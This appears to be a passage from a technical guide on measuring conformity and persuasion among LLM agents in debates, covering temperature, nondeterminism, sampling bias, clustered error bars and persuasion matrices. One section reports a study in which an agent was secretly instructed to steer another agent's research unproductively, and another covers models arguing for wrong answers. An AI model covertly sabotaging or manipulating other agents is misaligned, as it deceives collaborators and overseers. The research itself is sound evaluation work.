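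The formula is not an upper limit either. A model that gives the same answer on every independent call has $F = 0$, but may still abandon that answer when the prompt casts doubt on it. $F$ therefore helps explain the result of a solo run but cannot replace the run.

### The two effects of temperature

Temperature, $\tau$, controls how random each draw is. If the answer is a single token with probability $p_k$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is proportional to $p_k^{1/\tau}$. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. At $\tau = 0.5$, the 70, 20 and 10 per cent in the example become about 91, 7 and 2 per cent, and $F$ falls from 46 to 17 per cent.

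Changing the temperature also changes how much the agents disagree at the start. Five copies sampling from the original probabilities give at least two different answers 83 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent at $\tau = 0.5$. A lower temperature makes later answers less noisy but leaves the agents with less disagreement to discuss. For this reason, *The Cost of Consensus* used a temperature of 0.4 instead of 0. It reported that conformity was stronger when the initial answers were more diverse.

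These calculations apply to an answer given in one token. When the agent reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning but may hardly change the conclusion. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) counted the distinct answers among five replies from Qwen2.5-7B. The average was 1.18 at a temperature of 0.8, 1.45 at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. The extra randomness mostly changed the reasoning or the wording, and Qwen often gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

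Hao and colleagues tested how temperature affects their conformity measure on the disputed questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Temperature | Solo flip rate (%) | Strict conformity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 45.8 | 25.9 |
| 1.0 | 47.3 | 27.0 |

Raising the temperature made agents less stable on their own, but those that passed the stability check were no more likely to adopt a peer's answer. The drop in strict conformity is too small to interpret, since the 95 per cent interval at temperature 0 runs from 24.2 to 34.4.

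If the control uses a different temperature from the discussion, the comparison mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of the peers. In one set of debates by Becker and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B used its default temperature of 0.6, while the control without debate used 1.0. They later reran the control with the debate's sampling settings. On 98 questions where two of the three agents had read a false passage, accuracy without debate fell from 37.8 to 33.7 per cent, so the apparent benefit of debate rose from 2 to 6 percentage points. Both estimates were compatible with no benefit.

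### Low noise and biased consensus

Temperature can also affect which answer a group settles on. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026, presented at ICML) identified low noise as a key driver of biased agreement.

In one experiment, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios over seven rounds. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares turned into a strongly biased consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the initial preference affected the group less. A panel of six model judges showed the same pattern, where the bias was towards answers written by the judges' own model.

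Okawa explains this with a model from the physics of magnets. Let $x_t$ be the average choice in round $t$ when there are two options, with $-1$ meaning that everyone chose the first and $+1$ that everyone chose the second. In simplified form,

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J x_t + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $J$ is the combined pull of the peers, $g$ is each agent's own leaning, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between $-1$ and $+1$. When $J/\tau$ is above about 1, each round amplifies the group's current leaning; when it is below 1, noise wears the leaning down. With $J = 1$ and a slight leaning of $g = 0.05$, a group that starts evenly split ends with 98 per cent choosing the second option at $\tau = 0.5$, but only 52.5 per cent at $\tau = 2$. In a small group, chance blurs the threshold into a gradual change.

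Okawa tested eleven models on two tasks without correct answers, one of which was choosing between the symbols O and I. The temperature pattern broadly matched the prediction. However, a low temperature also makes each agent choose its preferred option more often when it is alone, so a group can look conformist merely because its members share a preference. With $J = 0$, the equation still gives near-unanimity if $\tau$ is small enough. Growth in the bias between rounds at a fixed temperature is therefore better evidence of influence than a difference in final agreement between temperatures. A solo run at each temperature would separate influence from shared preference more cleanly.

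These results are compatible with the finding that conformity intensified with initial diversity. Agents in a group that starts out divided have more disagreements to settle, so they can adopt one another's answers more often and still end up less unanimous than a group run at a low temperature.

### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Identical prompts often produce different replies even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. Hao and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature 0, and five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions.

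Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order of additions for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

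An AI lab requested 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

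Outputs can also vary when the server reuses stored calculations for the start of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this while sending each request alone, which rules out changes in batch size as the cause. Discussions may be particularly exposed because their prompts repeat the question and earlier replies. Fixing the random seed does not prevent either kind of variation, because a seed controls only the random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

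Replies with different wording often give the same answer, so the number of distinct replies overstates how much run-to-run variation affects flip counts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports two identical temperature-0 runs of four models on 6,596 versions of school maths problems. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes changed, about equally in each direction. These rates are far below GPT-4o's 22.4 per cent on graduate-level science. The models and servers differed, but harder questions probably also produce more near-ties between answers.

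Researchers have to measure the size of this effect for each model and set of questions. Server load varies over time, so running all the solo calls one day and all the discussions the next could create a difference between their results. Mixing the calls at random avoids this, and Hao and colleagues did so in their experiment on the number of correct peers.

### Studying only disputed questions

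Keeping only the questions on which agents initially disagreed selects those on which the model's answers are unstable, which can greatly increase flip rates. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 80 per cent of questions and splits its answers 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three options on the rest. Sampling every answer again would change 9.2 per cent of answers overall, but at least 46 per cent of those on the disputed questions.

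Selection also over-represents unusual answers to each question. If a model answers a question one way 95 per cent of the time, two independent draws differ in 9.5 per cent of cases. Five copies disagree only when at least one gives the rare answer, so when the question enters the sample, the rare answer makes up about 22 per cent of the initial answers instead of 5. Most agents that gave the rare answer will give the usual one on a second draw, which raises the expected flip rate from 9.5 to 25 per cent.

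A solo run that starts from the same recorded answers shares this distortion, so it remains a fair baseline. Alternatively, researchers can choose the questions with one set of calls and collect new initial answers for the experiment. This removes the excess of rare answers, but the questions are still unusually unstable.

The selected questions also differ between models, as Hao and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro show. Five copies of each model answered the same 4,900 questions, giving 24,500 agent-question pairs per model. The last column is the number of strict-conformity cases divided by 24,500.

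| Model | Disputed questions analysed | Solo flip rate on them (%) | Strict conformity among stable agents (%) | Strict conformity among all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0 | 29 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1 | 39 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9 | 22 | 0.6 |

Qwen3-Plus had the highest conformity rate among stable agents, but GPT-4o had more than five times as many strict-conformity cases because its copies disagreed more often. The rate is better for studying how agents respond to disagreement, while the count shows how often strict conformity would occur across an ordinary set of questions. Hao and colleagues had to drop Llama-3-8B because its copies disagreed on only 67 questions.

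Missing answers can skew the selection of questions in the opposite direction, towards easier ones. Shu dropped a code sample once any judge's reply was unreadable, leaving 323 of the original 600 after one round. Of the dropped samples, 31.1 per cent had begun with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7 per cent of those that remained. Comparing all 600 samples before the discussion with the remaining ones afterwards would have overstated the growth in agreement by about 13 percentage points. Shu avoided this by following the same 291 samples through every round, though these were mostly easier cases.

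### Comparing answer distributions

All these difficulties arise because measuring a flip means comparing one random answer with another. The missing-word test by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou avoids this by comparing whole distributions of answers. They ran it at temperature 1 in October 2026 on ten sentences and six models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

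Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times. Words it wrote in at least five of these trials counted as its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the first had never written, at three levels of closeness in meaning to its favourite. In the main test, the model chose from four options: a pair of these words and two fillers with quite different meanings. It chose 100 times alone and 100 times with each group size (one, two, five or ten invented participants). The participants all gave the word of the pair that the model had chosen less often alone. The options appeared in the same 100 orders in every condition, so their position could not explain a difference.

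The conformity shift for $n$ participants is

$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0},$$

where $k_n$ is the number of trials in which the model chose the participants' word, $N_n$ is the number of valid trials, and a subscript of 0 marks the trials alone. In one case, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone. It chose "spectacular" in 9 per cent of trials with one participant, 99 per cent with two and 100 per cent with five. The shift cannot exceed the room available. The same model chose "confusing" over "complicated" 39 per cent of the time alone, so its shift of 61 points with five participants means that it followed them every time.

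The average shift depended strongly on what the participants said. The table compares the model's favourite word with each kind of alternative when ten participants gave that alternative.

| Participants' word | Average shift (points) | Questions with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| Another preferred word | 49 | 31 of 36 |
| Never written, close in meaning | 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Never written, somewhat similar | 24 | 28 of 60 |
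| Never written, very different | 0 | 0 of 60 |

The last column counts increases found with any number of participants. For preferred words, the shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model's average moved by more than 2 points towards a word with a very different meaning. The average shift was larger with five participants than with one, but increasing the number to ten changed it by less than 3 points. Occasionally a model moved away from the group. One model chose "deserted" over "empty" 43 per cent of the time when alone, but only 2 per cent when five participants had chosen "deserted".

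Random sampling can produce sizeable differences between conditions, even with 100 trials in each. If a model chooses each of two words half the time, the share of trials in which it chooses a given word will differ by up to 14 points between two sets of 100 trials in 95 per cent of comparisons. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou therefore used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the participants had no effect, and set a stricter threshold because they made many comparisons.

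They also compared whole distributions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the options' shares. In finite samples, this distance is almost never zero, even when nothing has changed. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the labels "alone" and "with participants" among the answers 20,000 times and checking how often the shuffled data differ as much as the real data. The models chose a filler in only 583 of 197,976 trials, so the full comparison added little here. It would matter more in a debate where peers push an agent towards an answer that nobody gave.

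A small bias remains because the solo trials both determine which word the participants give and serve as the baseline. A word that happened to come up less often in those trials therefore has a baseline that is slightly too low. If the two words were equally likely, this would create an apparent shift of about 4 points, much too small to explain the average shift of 49.

The main limitation is scope, because the figure for preferred words comes from 36 questions, only two of them from Gemini 4 Argon, and choosing a word is quite different from solving a problem. The model also never saw an earlier answer of its own, so the shift describes how participants affect a first answer and is not a flip rate.

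### Agents on the same question are not independent

Error bars depend on how many independent observations a study has. Five agents answering one question provide fewer than five independent observations, because they face the same difficulty, are often copies of the same model, and read one another's replies after round 0. If the question is misleading, several of them may change to the same wrong answer together.

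The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to model evaluations, measures the loss of information:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)r.$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents per question and $r$ is the correlation between their outcomes on the same question. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, $D = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. The five agents carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and the error bar should be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as wide as one that treats them as independent. For a flip rate of 37 per cent among 5,200 agent-question pairs, the margin of error grows from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

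The correlation differs between measures and has to be estimated from the data. The published interval for Hao and colleagues' strict conformity rate, 27.5 to 31.2 per cent, accounts for clustering by question. Treating the 3,277 stable pairs as independent would give 27.7 to 30.9. The difference corresponds to a design effect of about 1.4 and a correlation of roughly 0.2. The correlation may be this low because agents in the minority on a question tend to switch while those in the majority stay put. Clustering can affect other measures far more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

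### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many artificial datasets from the real one. In a discussion study, each draw should select a whole question together with all its agents, rounds and control runs. The procedure is as follows:

1. From a study of $Q$ questions, draw $Q$ questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
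2. Recalculate the complete result on this artificial dataset, including any weights that were estimated from the data.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Hao and colleagues used 20,000 repetitions for their strict conformity intervals. The library *evalci* (2026) includes this kind of resampling for model evaluations.

Keeping each question's discussion and control runs together also makes comparisons more precise, because a question that produces many flips in one condition often does so in the other. For example, the gap between Hao and colleagues' two re-ask wordings is 7.9 percentage points, with a paired interval of 4.4 to 11.6. Combining the two separate error bars as if they came from different questions would make the interval about a quarter wider.

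The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of questions. The five-agent log has only one, so the bootstrap would draw it every time and return a flip rate of 60 per cent with no uncertainty. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard clustered methods, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5 per cent false-positive rate can have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against the usual normal-approximation intervals for fewer than a few hundred questions.

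The unit of resampling has to match the intended conclusion. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou resampled the 60 combinations of model and sentence, but all six models saw the same ten sentences, so the intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about new sentences. Shu's data contained several models' solutions to the same programming problems, so Shu resampled problems instead of individual solutions. Unanimity grew by 4.3 percentage points more with full debate than when judges saw only their peers' verdicts, with an interval of 0.7 to 8.1.

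### More runs or more questions

Repeating a discussion reduces the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having chosen a particular set of questions. If $V$ is the variance between questions' true rates and $S$ is the average variance between runs of the same question, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\left(V + \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

for $Q$ questions with $K$ runs each. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $V = 1/12$ and $S = 1/6$. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions always halves it.

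In a discussion study, each repetition has to rerun the whole discussion from round 0. Asking one agent again after its peers have replied shows only how much that last answer varies. It doesn't show whether a different first answer would have led the group to a different outcome, which the low-temperature experiments suggest can happen.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise with less computation, unless that temperature is the one of interest. In the same example, temperature 0 turns every chance of success above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at temperature 1. The result is therefore no more precise than that single run, and repeated runs can no longer improve it. The change in temperature can also shift the average score. If the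 chances were spread evenly from one third to 1, it would rise from 67 to 75 per cent.

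## Persuasion matrices: measuring which agent moves which

A persuasion matrix breaks peer adoptions down by pairs of agents. Each row is a source, the agent whose answer may be adopted, and each column is a target, the agent that may adopt it. Each cell gives the adoption rate for that pair. The matrix shows whether every agent has some influence or one agent sways all the others, which a group's flip rate does not show.

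### Filling in the cells

The cell for source $i$ and target $j$ is the number of times $j$ adopted $i$'s answer, divided by the number of times $j$ saw $i$ disagree with it:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\#\{a_{j,t} = a_{i,t-1} \ \text{and}\ a_{i,t-1} \neq a_{j,t-1}\}}{\#\{a_{i,t-1} \neq a_{j,t-1}\}}.$$

Both counts run over every question and round in which $j$ saw $i$'s reply. Cases where the two already agreed are left out because $j$ had nothing to adopt. For the five-agent log, the counts are:

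| Source | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Agent 2 | 1 of 1 | – | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Agent 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | – | no cases | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | no cases | – | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 1 of 5 |
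| Column total | 4 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 24 |

Each row shows how persuasive an agent is, and each column shows how susceptible an agent is. Agents 3 and 4 look the most persuasive and are never persuaded themselves. A row can be summarised by pooling its counts, which gives 75 per cent for agent 3, or by averaging its three cell rates, which gives 83 per cent. Pooling gives the most weight to the agent's most frequent opponent, whereas averaging gives a cell with one case as much weight as a cell with hundreds.

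The diagonal is empty here because no agent is its own peer. In a matrix that compares models rather than individual agents, the diagonal shows how often a model adopts the answer of its own copy. These cells need a solo baseline most, because the model is likely to reach its copy's answer by itself. The difference $P_{ij} - P_{ji}$ measures asymmetry. For example, agent 3 moved agent 1 in one of two cases, and agent 1 never moved agent 3.

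The denominator counts the times one agent could have influenced another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish the messages an agent is exposed to from the smaller part that shapes its beliefs. A low rate may therefore mean that the target considered the answer and rejected it, or that it made little use of that part of a long prompt.

The matrix should show counts beside the rates because many cells contain little data. A rate of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 15 to 85 if it comes from 2 of 4 cases, and 45 to 55 if it comes from 200 of 400. Even these intervals assume that cases are independent, but repeated rounds on the same question are not. Similar models rarely disagree, so the diagonal often has the fewest cases, and those come from unusual questions. A statistical model can pull sparse cells towards the values predicted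 from their rows and columns, but this hides the exceptions that the matrix could reveal.

### Holding accuracy fixed

A strong model can look persuasive simply because it is usually right. Suppose every target adopts a correct answer half the time and a wrong one a fifth of the time, regardless of which model gives it. If model A is right in 80 per cent of its disagreements and model B in 30 per cent, A's row average is 44 per cent and B's is 29, a 15-point gap that comes entirely from accuracy.

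Separate matrices for correct and wrong sources remove this effect. The matrix for wrong sources needs to be split again by whether the target was right or held a different wrong answer. In the five-agent log, wrong agents adopted a correct source's answer in 0 of 10 cases. Correct agents adopted a wrong source's answer in 6 of 10, and wrong agents switched to another wrong answer in 2 of 4. The overall figure of 8 in 24 does not show that all 8 adopted answers were wrong.

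Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, use two similar rates, correction and subversion. Correction is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right after seeing a correct peer, and subversion is the chance that a correct agent becomes wrong after seeing a wrong peer. Subversion counts a switch to any wrong answer, including one the peer never gave, so it can be higher than the adoption rate.

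Splitting by correctness does not make the questions comparable. When a weak model corrects a strong one, the question is probably fairly easy, and the strong model can recognise its slip once it sees the right answer, whereas a weak model corrected by a strong one may be unable to check the answer. To compare two sources fairly, the experimenter must have each argue for the same answer to the same question, with the same target.

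### Sharing credit among several peers

The log contains three flips, but the matrix counts eight adoptions. When agent 5 moves from 18 to 15, agents 3 and 4 each receive full credit. When agent 1 gives up its answer of 12 one round later, all four of its peers each receive full credit. Several methods exist for dividing the credit, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Method | Treatment of agent 5's move to 15 | Main assumption |
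|---|---|---|
| Split credit | Half each to agents 3 and 4 | Everyone who gave the answer contributed equally |
| Regression | One joint weight for agents 3 and 4 | Peers' contributions add up and stay constant |
| One-to-one test | Agent 5 sees only agent 3, then only agent 4 in a fresh run | Influence in a pair carries over to a group |
| Scripted peers | The experimenter changes agent 4's answer and keeps agent 3's | Scripted replies resemble real ones |

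Splitting the credit gives agents 3 and 4 1.25 adoptions each and agents 2 and 5 a quarter each, which adds up to the three flips. But the rates then depend on group size. A target that always followed four unanimous peers would show 25 per cent in each cell, while one that always followed a single peer would show 100. Splitting the credit also doesn't account for how agents reached their answers. Agent 5 gets a quarter of the credit for moving agent 1, although agent 5 had itself only just moved to 15, perhaps because of agents 3 and 4. Agent 2's flip supplied a third of the total credit, even though agent 2 also moved to 15 in the solo run.

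Regression uses the variation in who said what over many rounds. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five agents post short messages about an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds. They converted each message into a sentiment score and fitted the model

$$x(t+1) = W x(t),$$

where $x(t)$ holds the five scores in round $t$ and each row of $W$ contains weights that add up to 1. Each agent's next score is thus a weighted average of everyone's current scores. In this notation a row belongs to the listener, so the columns show who is influential.

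The fit was close for five copies of DeepSeek V3, with a sum of residuals of 0.0087, and poor for Mistral Large, at 1.10. A close fit does not guarantee accurate weights, because once the agents agree, any weights that sum to 1 predict the next round equally well. Only rounds with disagreement help identify the weights. The same problem affects discrete answers: agents 3 and 4 give identical answers throughout the log, so regression cannot separate their effects. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds that fitted weights reflect both the agents' behaviour and the network they were placed in, so weights from one arrangement may not hold in another.

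One-to-one tests avoid the credit problem because only one peer could have supplied the answer. Choi and colleagues did this inside a five-agent debate by letting each agent see a single peer. It is doubtful that the results apply to larger groups. When Hao and colleagues preset the peers' answers, a second correct peer raised the correction rate far more than the first did. Adding up effects measured in pairs would not have shown this.

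With scripted peers, the experimenter can change one reply and leave the others alone. This gives the most direct evidence of cause, but it can mislead when peers give the same answer. If agents 3 and 4 both answer 15, and either reply is enough to make agent 5 switch to 15, changing only one of them has no effect. A test that changes them one at a time would therefore show no influence from either agent.

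### Persuasion rates between models

The largest published matrices use one-to-one tests in which a real model argues for an assigned answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, three of them with thinking mode both on and off, for a total of ten versions. In every cell of the matrix, the persuader had to treat a wrong answer to an MMLU question as true and argue for it. The target, which had answered correctly alone, read the message and replied with a single letter.

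Some persuaders wrote out their reasoning before composing the message. Showing this reasoning to the target raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. Turning on thinking in the targets lowered the rate at which they gave in by 3.4 points when the message didn't include the persuader's reasoning and by 10.4 points when it did.

The matrix varied more across its columns (the targets) than across its rows (the persuaders). Weaker models gave in more often, but stronger models were not clearly better at persuading. This would make sense if much of strong models' influence in ordinary debates comes from being right, because here every persuader had to defend a wrong answer.

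A row average also partly reflects message length. Zhao and colleagues took one pair, Hunyuan-7B persuading Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced the thinking with other text. Each replacement was the same length as the original, except when the replacement was the other model's thinking.

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 |
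| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Another model's thinking on the question | 32.4 |

Padding produced most of the gain, and repeating the conclusion did better than reasoning. Content still mattered, since an argument was less effective with thinking that conflicted with it than with no thinking. A model that writes long replies may therefore seem persuasive because of their length, an effect that a limit on message length would remove.

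The persuasion rates depend partly on how the answers were assigned to options. The correct answer was always option A and the persuader's was always option D, and swapping them changed the rates but preserved the pattern across models. The rates in the matrix also cannot be multiplied to predict persuasion along a chain of agents. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2 per cent of cases when it argued directly, but in only 19.6 per cent when Llama-3-8B passed the argument on in its own words. On opinion questions, an intermediary sometimes made persuasion slightly more successful.

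### Shifts in belief

An argument can weaken an agent's belief without changing its answer. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, therefore filled a matrix with changes in belief. Nine models took turns as "convincer" and "skeptic", each playing an invented person. Roy queried the skeptic repeatedly to estimate how its belief was spread over the possible answers, before and after it read the convincer's argument, and compared the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

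$$\text{JSD}(b, b') = H\!\left(\frac{b+b'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(b)+H(b')}{2}.$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the beliefs before and after, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. With entropy in bits, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

In Roy's matrix, the columns for the most resistant skeptics had values of about 0.03 to 0.05, and few pairs were symmetric. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the exact formula. On a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.03 bits corresponds to a move from 50 to 70 per cent, which hardly counts as resistance. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, in which case 0.03 corresponds to a move from 50 to about 54 per cent.

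The divergence also doesn't show whether a skeptic moved toward or away from the argued position, so an argument that backfires scores the same as one that succeeds. Like total variation distance, it picks up chance differences between samples. Querying a skeptic twice without showing it an argument would give a baseline to subtract.

### Large effects in some pairs and none in others

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated effects for pairs of more recent models in longer interactions. In one setting, two AI research agents worked on the same problem and shared a forum. In some runs, one agent had a hidden instruction to steer the other's research in an unproductive direction. A grading model then judged whether the other agent's work had moved substantially in that direction. Each cell in the matrix is the difference in how often this happened between runs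 with and without the instruction for the same pair, so it excludes changes of direction that would have happened anyway.

Across all pairs, the instruction raised the share of redirected projects by 21 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairs and exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was paired with a copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had large effects on at least two of the three targets. The effects of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller OpenAI models were small or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

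The source mattered a great deal in this matrix, unlike in the one by Zhao and colleagues. One possible reason is that the agents had up to 16 turns and had to find their own way to influence the other agent, which leaves more room for skill than a single message defending a given answer. Willingness to persuade may matter too. Smith and colleagues note that some models refused their assigned role in other settings, and if a cell includes every agent that received the instruction, a refusal counts as a failure to persuade.

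The 11 pairs without a significant effect may still have had a moderate one. With 100 runs per condition and scenario, as in most of the study's settings, only effects of about 13 to 25 points can be detected reliably in a single cell. The target in the research setting was 102 runs per pair with the instruction and 51 without it. An average over all pairs is far more precise than any single cell, but it doesn't show which pairs account for the effect.

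### What one score per model leaves out

A matrix of 20 debaters has 380 cells off the diagonal, and a ranking is easier to read. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a score $\theta$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$p(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, applied it to 22 debaters: 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. They held 192 debates on British politics on PERSUASIO, a platform that tracked each side's claims and declared one side the winner when the other conceded or withdrew its original claim. A draw counted as half a win for each side. There are 231 possible pairings, so at least 39 pairs never met. The model can still rank them by their results against shared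 opponents, if strength against one opponent carries over to others.

For a second ranking, crowdworkers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, with 42 judgments per pairing. All nine AI systems ranked above all 13 students. In the ranking based on formal winners, the AI systems dropped substantially and the students were competitive. Sounding persuasive evidently differs from getting an opponent to concede, and a persuasion matrix built from changed answers comes closer to measuring concessions.

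Even with complete data, a Bradley–Terry score mixes persuasiveness with stubbornness. Suppose $i$ moves $j$ at a rate $s_i u_j$, where $s_i$ is the source's persuasiveness and $u_j$ the target's susceptibility. If we count only the exchanges in which exactly one of them moves, and both rates are low, then $i$ wins a share of about

$$\frac{s_i u_j}{s_i u_j + s_j u_i} = \frac{s_i/u_i}{s_i/u_i + s_j/u_j}.$$

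This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $e^{\theta_i} = s_i/u_i$. An agent that often moves others and is often moved gets the same score as one that rarely moves others and is rarely moved, yet the two would behave very differently in a group. Reporting the row and column averages separately distinguishes them.

Two averages per model still cannot describe influence that depends on the particular pair. If A usually sways B, B sways C and C sways A, all equally often, Bradley–Terry gives them identical scores and predicts an even contest in every pair. Smith and colleagues found a less clear-cut example when agents negotiated a meeting time. Telling an agent to persuade raised the share of runs in which it got its preferred slot from 2.7 to 36.3 per cent, but 34.9 per cent of runs ended with no meeting, most often because the agent turned down a compromise from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction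 worsened the agent's outcome in five of the six pairs with that model as the target and improved it in seven of the twelve others. The overall average effect, which was close to zero, describes few of the pairs.

Influence also varies between questions. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted influence weights separately to each question in discussions among five agents and found that the weights differed considerably. An agent tended to dominate when it started out more confident in its answer than the others were in theirs, whether or not it was right. Each fixed cell in a persuasion matrix is therefore an average over the test questions, and a different set of questions could change it even with the same models.

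### Names and group labels

Agents normally know which earlier answer was their own and which came from a peer. Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the labels, so that an agent could not tell which of the two answers it had written. They compared conformity, the adoption rate defined above, with obstinacy, the rate at which an agent repeats its own answer after a disagreement.

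On questions in professional medicine, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0 per cent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 per cent. Without labels, the rates were 51.2 and 48.8. The gap between them fell from 60.8 points to 2.4. In their model of the process, this gap has two parts:

$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total weight}},$$

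where $\alpha$ is the weight the agent already gave each answer and $w$ is the extra weight an answer gains from being labelled as the peer's or its own. Between copies of one model, the $\alpha$ terms cancel on average, because either copy could have given either answer. The gap that remains measures the effect of the labels. Between different models the terms need not cancel, so the anonymous gap has to be measured and subtracted.

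On the diagonal, a copy that cannot identify its own answer should adopt its peer's about as often as it keeps its own, so an adoption rate near 50 per cent does not indicate deference. The labels increased deference to the peer in 18 of 20 model-benchmark combinations. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels cut subversion, the harmful kind of influence, by 64 per cent but correction by only 15 per cent.

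Group labels can also change the values in a persuasion matrix. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. Without group labels, the models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time. The table shows the rates when labels placed the peers in the model's own group or another.

| Groups | Own group (%) | Other group (%) |
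|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The last row shows that model names in the prompts can bias a matrix. The diagonal would have come out 9.5 points higher than the cells with GPT as the source, although the peers' answers were identical. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the no-label rate to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the group effects, so the bias may be smaller in debates where agents write out their reasoning. Running the matrix once with true labels and again with no labels or swapped names would show how large the bias is.

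### Speaking order

When agents speak in turn instead of all at once, only the first speaker's opening answer is independent. Suppose the second speaker would have answered 12 alone, but reads the first speaker's 15 and writes 15 too. In the log, the two agents appear to have agreed from the start. The matrix records neither a disagreement nor an adoption, so it omits the first speaker's influence.

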